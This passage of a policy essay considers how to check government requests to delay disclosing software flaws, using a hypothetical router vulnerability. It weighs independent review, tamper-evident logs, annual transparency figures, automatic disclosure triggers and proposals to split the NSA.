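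Review by a body that has no offensive mission and the power to refuse would change the outcome most. CISA could assess the danger to American homes and small offices, but it couldn't check the agency's claims about the smuggler, and officials usually give way when told that lives are at stake. A reviewer could deal with this by asking about things it can check, such as whether the agency has another way to read the same mail or could finish within two weeks. CISA would also need enough staff to answer within days.

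If the agency had learned of the flaw from a clearinghouse, a rule keeping defensive reports away from offensive staff would have prevented the request. But an engineer told the agency, so the rule would have to bind the company as well. For example, Anthropic engineers who reportedly help NSA with offensive work shouldn't be able to see the company's list of unreported flaws. This separation may lead defenders to waste time chasing an intruder who turns out to work for their own government, but that is a smaller problem than companies refusing to report flaws at all.

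The company could also record the request in a tamper-evident log. It would publish a hash of the letter on the day it arrived, and each new entry would include the hash of the one before, so nobody could later remove a letter without changing every entry after it. Anthropic's ledger is close to this, since withdrawn entries stay visible. But until Anthropic tells a maintainer about a finding, outsiders see only a hash, a date and the words "pre-disclosure", so the router flaw would look the same as thousands of others waiting for staff to handle them. The log would also miss any request that was never written down.

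The company could partly fix this by reporting each year how many delays governments had requested, how many it had granted and how long the longest had lasted. Readers could then tell whether a delay for one router flaw was an exception or part of a routine arrangement. The figures would be awkward for a company that had granted forty delays, which is another good reason to publish them. The law limits how precisely companies may report secret surveillance orders, but a voluntary request isn't such an order. The figures would show little about whether any single delay was justified.

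Disclosing a flaw automatically at signs of hostile use is the easiest rule to support, but it is also the hardest to trigger. According to Zorz, OpenAI's plan has responders revisit the schedule if attackers exploit the flaw, if it leaks, if a public code change exposes it or if the fix stalls. In the router case, only the company and the agency know what an attack through the login page would look like. A security firm that saw odd traffic wouldn't recognize the attack, and the agency would be reluctant to raise an alarm that ended its own access. The company should therefore give a coordinator enough detail to watch for attacks from the first day of the delay. It should also prepare a workaround, such as instructions for turning off remote access, because the router's maker won't have started on a patch.

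With all of these measures, the company would probably tell the maker within two weeks instead of after 90 days. Without the independent reviewer and the fixed limit, the other measures would mostly document a bad decision rather than prevent it.

### Splitting NSA, and the secrets that protect lives

Schneier has proposed a more drastic separation. In a 2015 Schneier on Security essay, *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA*, he recalled suggesting that the government split the NSA into one organization for foreign espionage and another for defense. President Obama's review group had similarly recommended in 2013 that the NSA's defensive directorate become a separate agency.

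Schneier's own example, Hacking Team, convinced him that splitting NSA wouldn't be enough. The Italian company sold spying software to governments, some of them repressive. In July 2015 unknown hackers stole and published its files, including the flaws it used. Schneier thought NSA had probably broken into the company years earlier and could have had those flaws fixed, though he had no direct evidence. If he was right, the espionage half of a divided NSA would still have learned of the flaws first and had to choose whether to pass them on. He concluded that it wouldn't pass them on while the government put surveillance ahead of security.

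NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive organizations about a decade ago. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that current and former officials consider the merger a failure. In September 2026 the agency began a reorganization that partly reverses it, with separate centers for cybersecurity and global intelligence, each under its own chief. NSA's elite hackers are likely to go to the intelligence center. One general still commands both NSA and Cyber Command, so someone responsible for both centers would settle a dispute between them over a router flaw.

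A full split would give the router's owners an advocate with technical skill and no use for the flaw. But defenders would learn less from the people who break into systems, who know best which flaws are dangerous. Healey and Daniel also recall that NSA's own hackers sometimes wanted to warn the maker, and an agency devoted entirely to espionage might have fewer people who think that way. Schneier's proposal tends to understate these drawbacks.

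Intelligence agencies reply to all such proposals that some secrets protect lives. Daniel made the government's case in 2014, writing that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack. This is surely true of some flaws. A patch can also reveal a source. Schneier acknowledged that if flaws kept getting fixed soon after dealers offered them for sale, the dealers would suspect that someone was spying on them and take more care.

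Outsiders can't examine the successes, while the failures become public, so neither side can compare the lives saved with the lives lost. Leaving a flaw open can also endanger lives, as it did when WannaCry used EternalBlue and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. The claim that an open flaw will save lives is most convincing when it concerns a particular plot, and then the agency needs the flaw only for a limited time. If it needs access to the router for ten days to find a shipment of explosives, a two-week delay is enough. If it wants access indefinitely because intelligence targets own the router, it is asking four million households to bear a risk for the sake of routine spying, and the official on the telephone should have to defend that to somebody who doesn't work for him.
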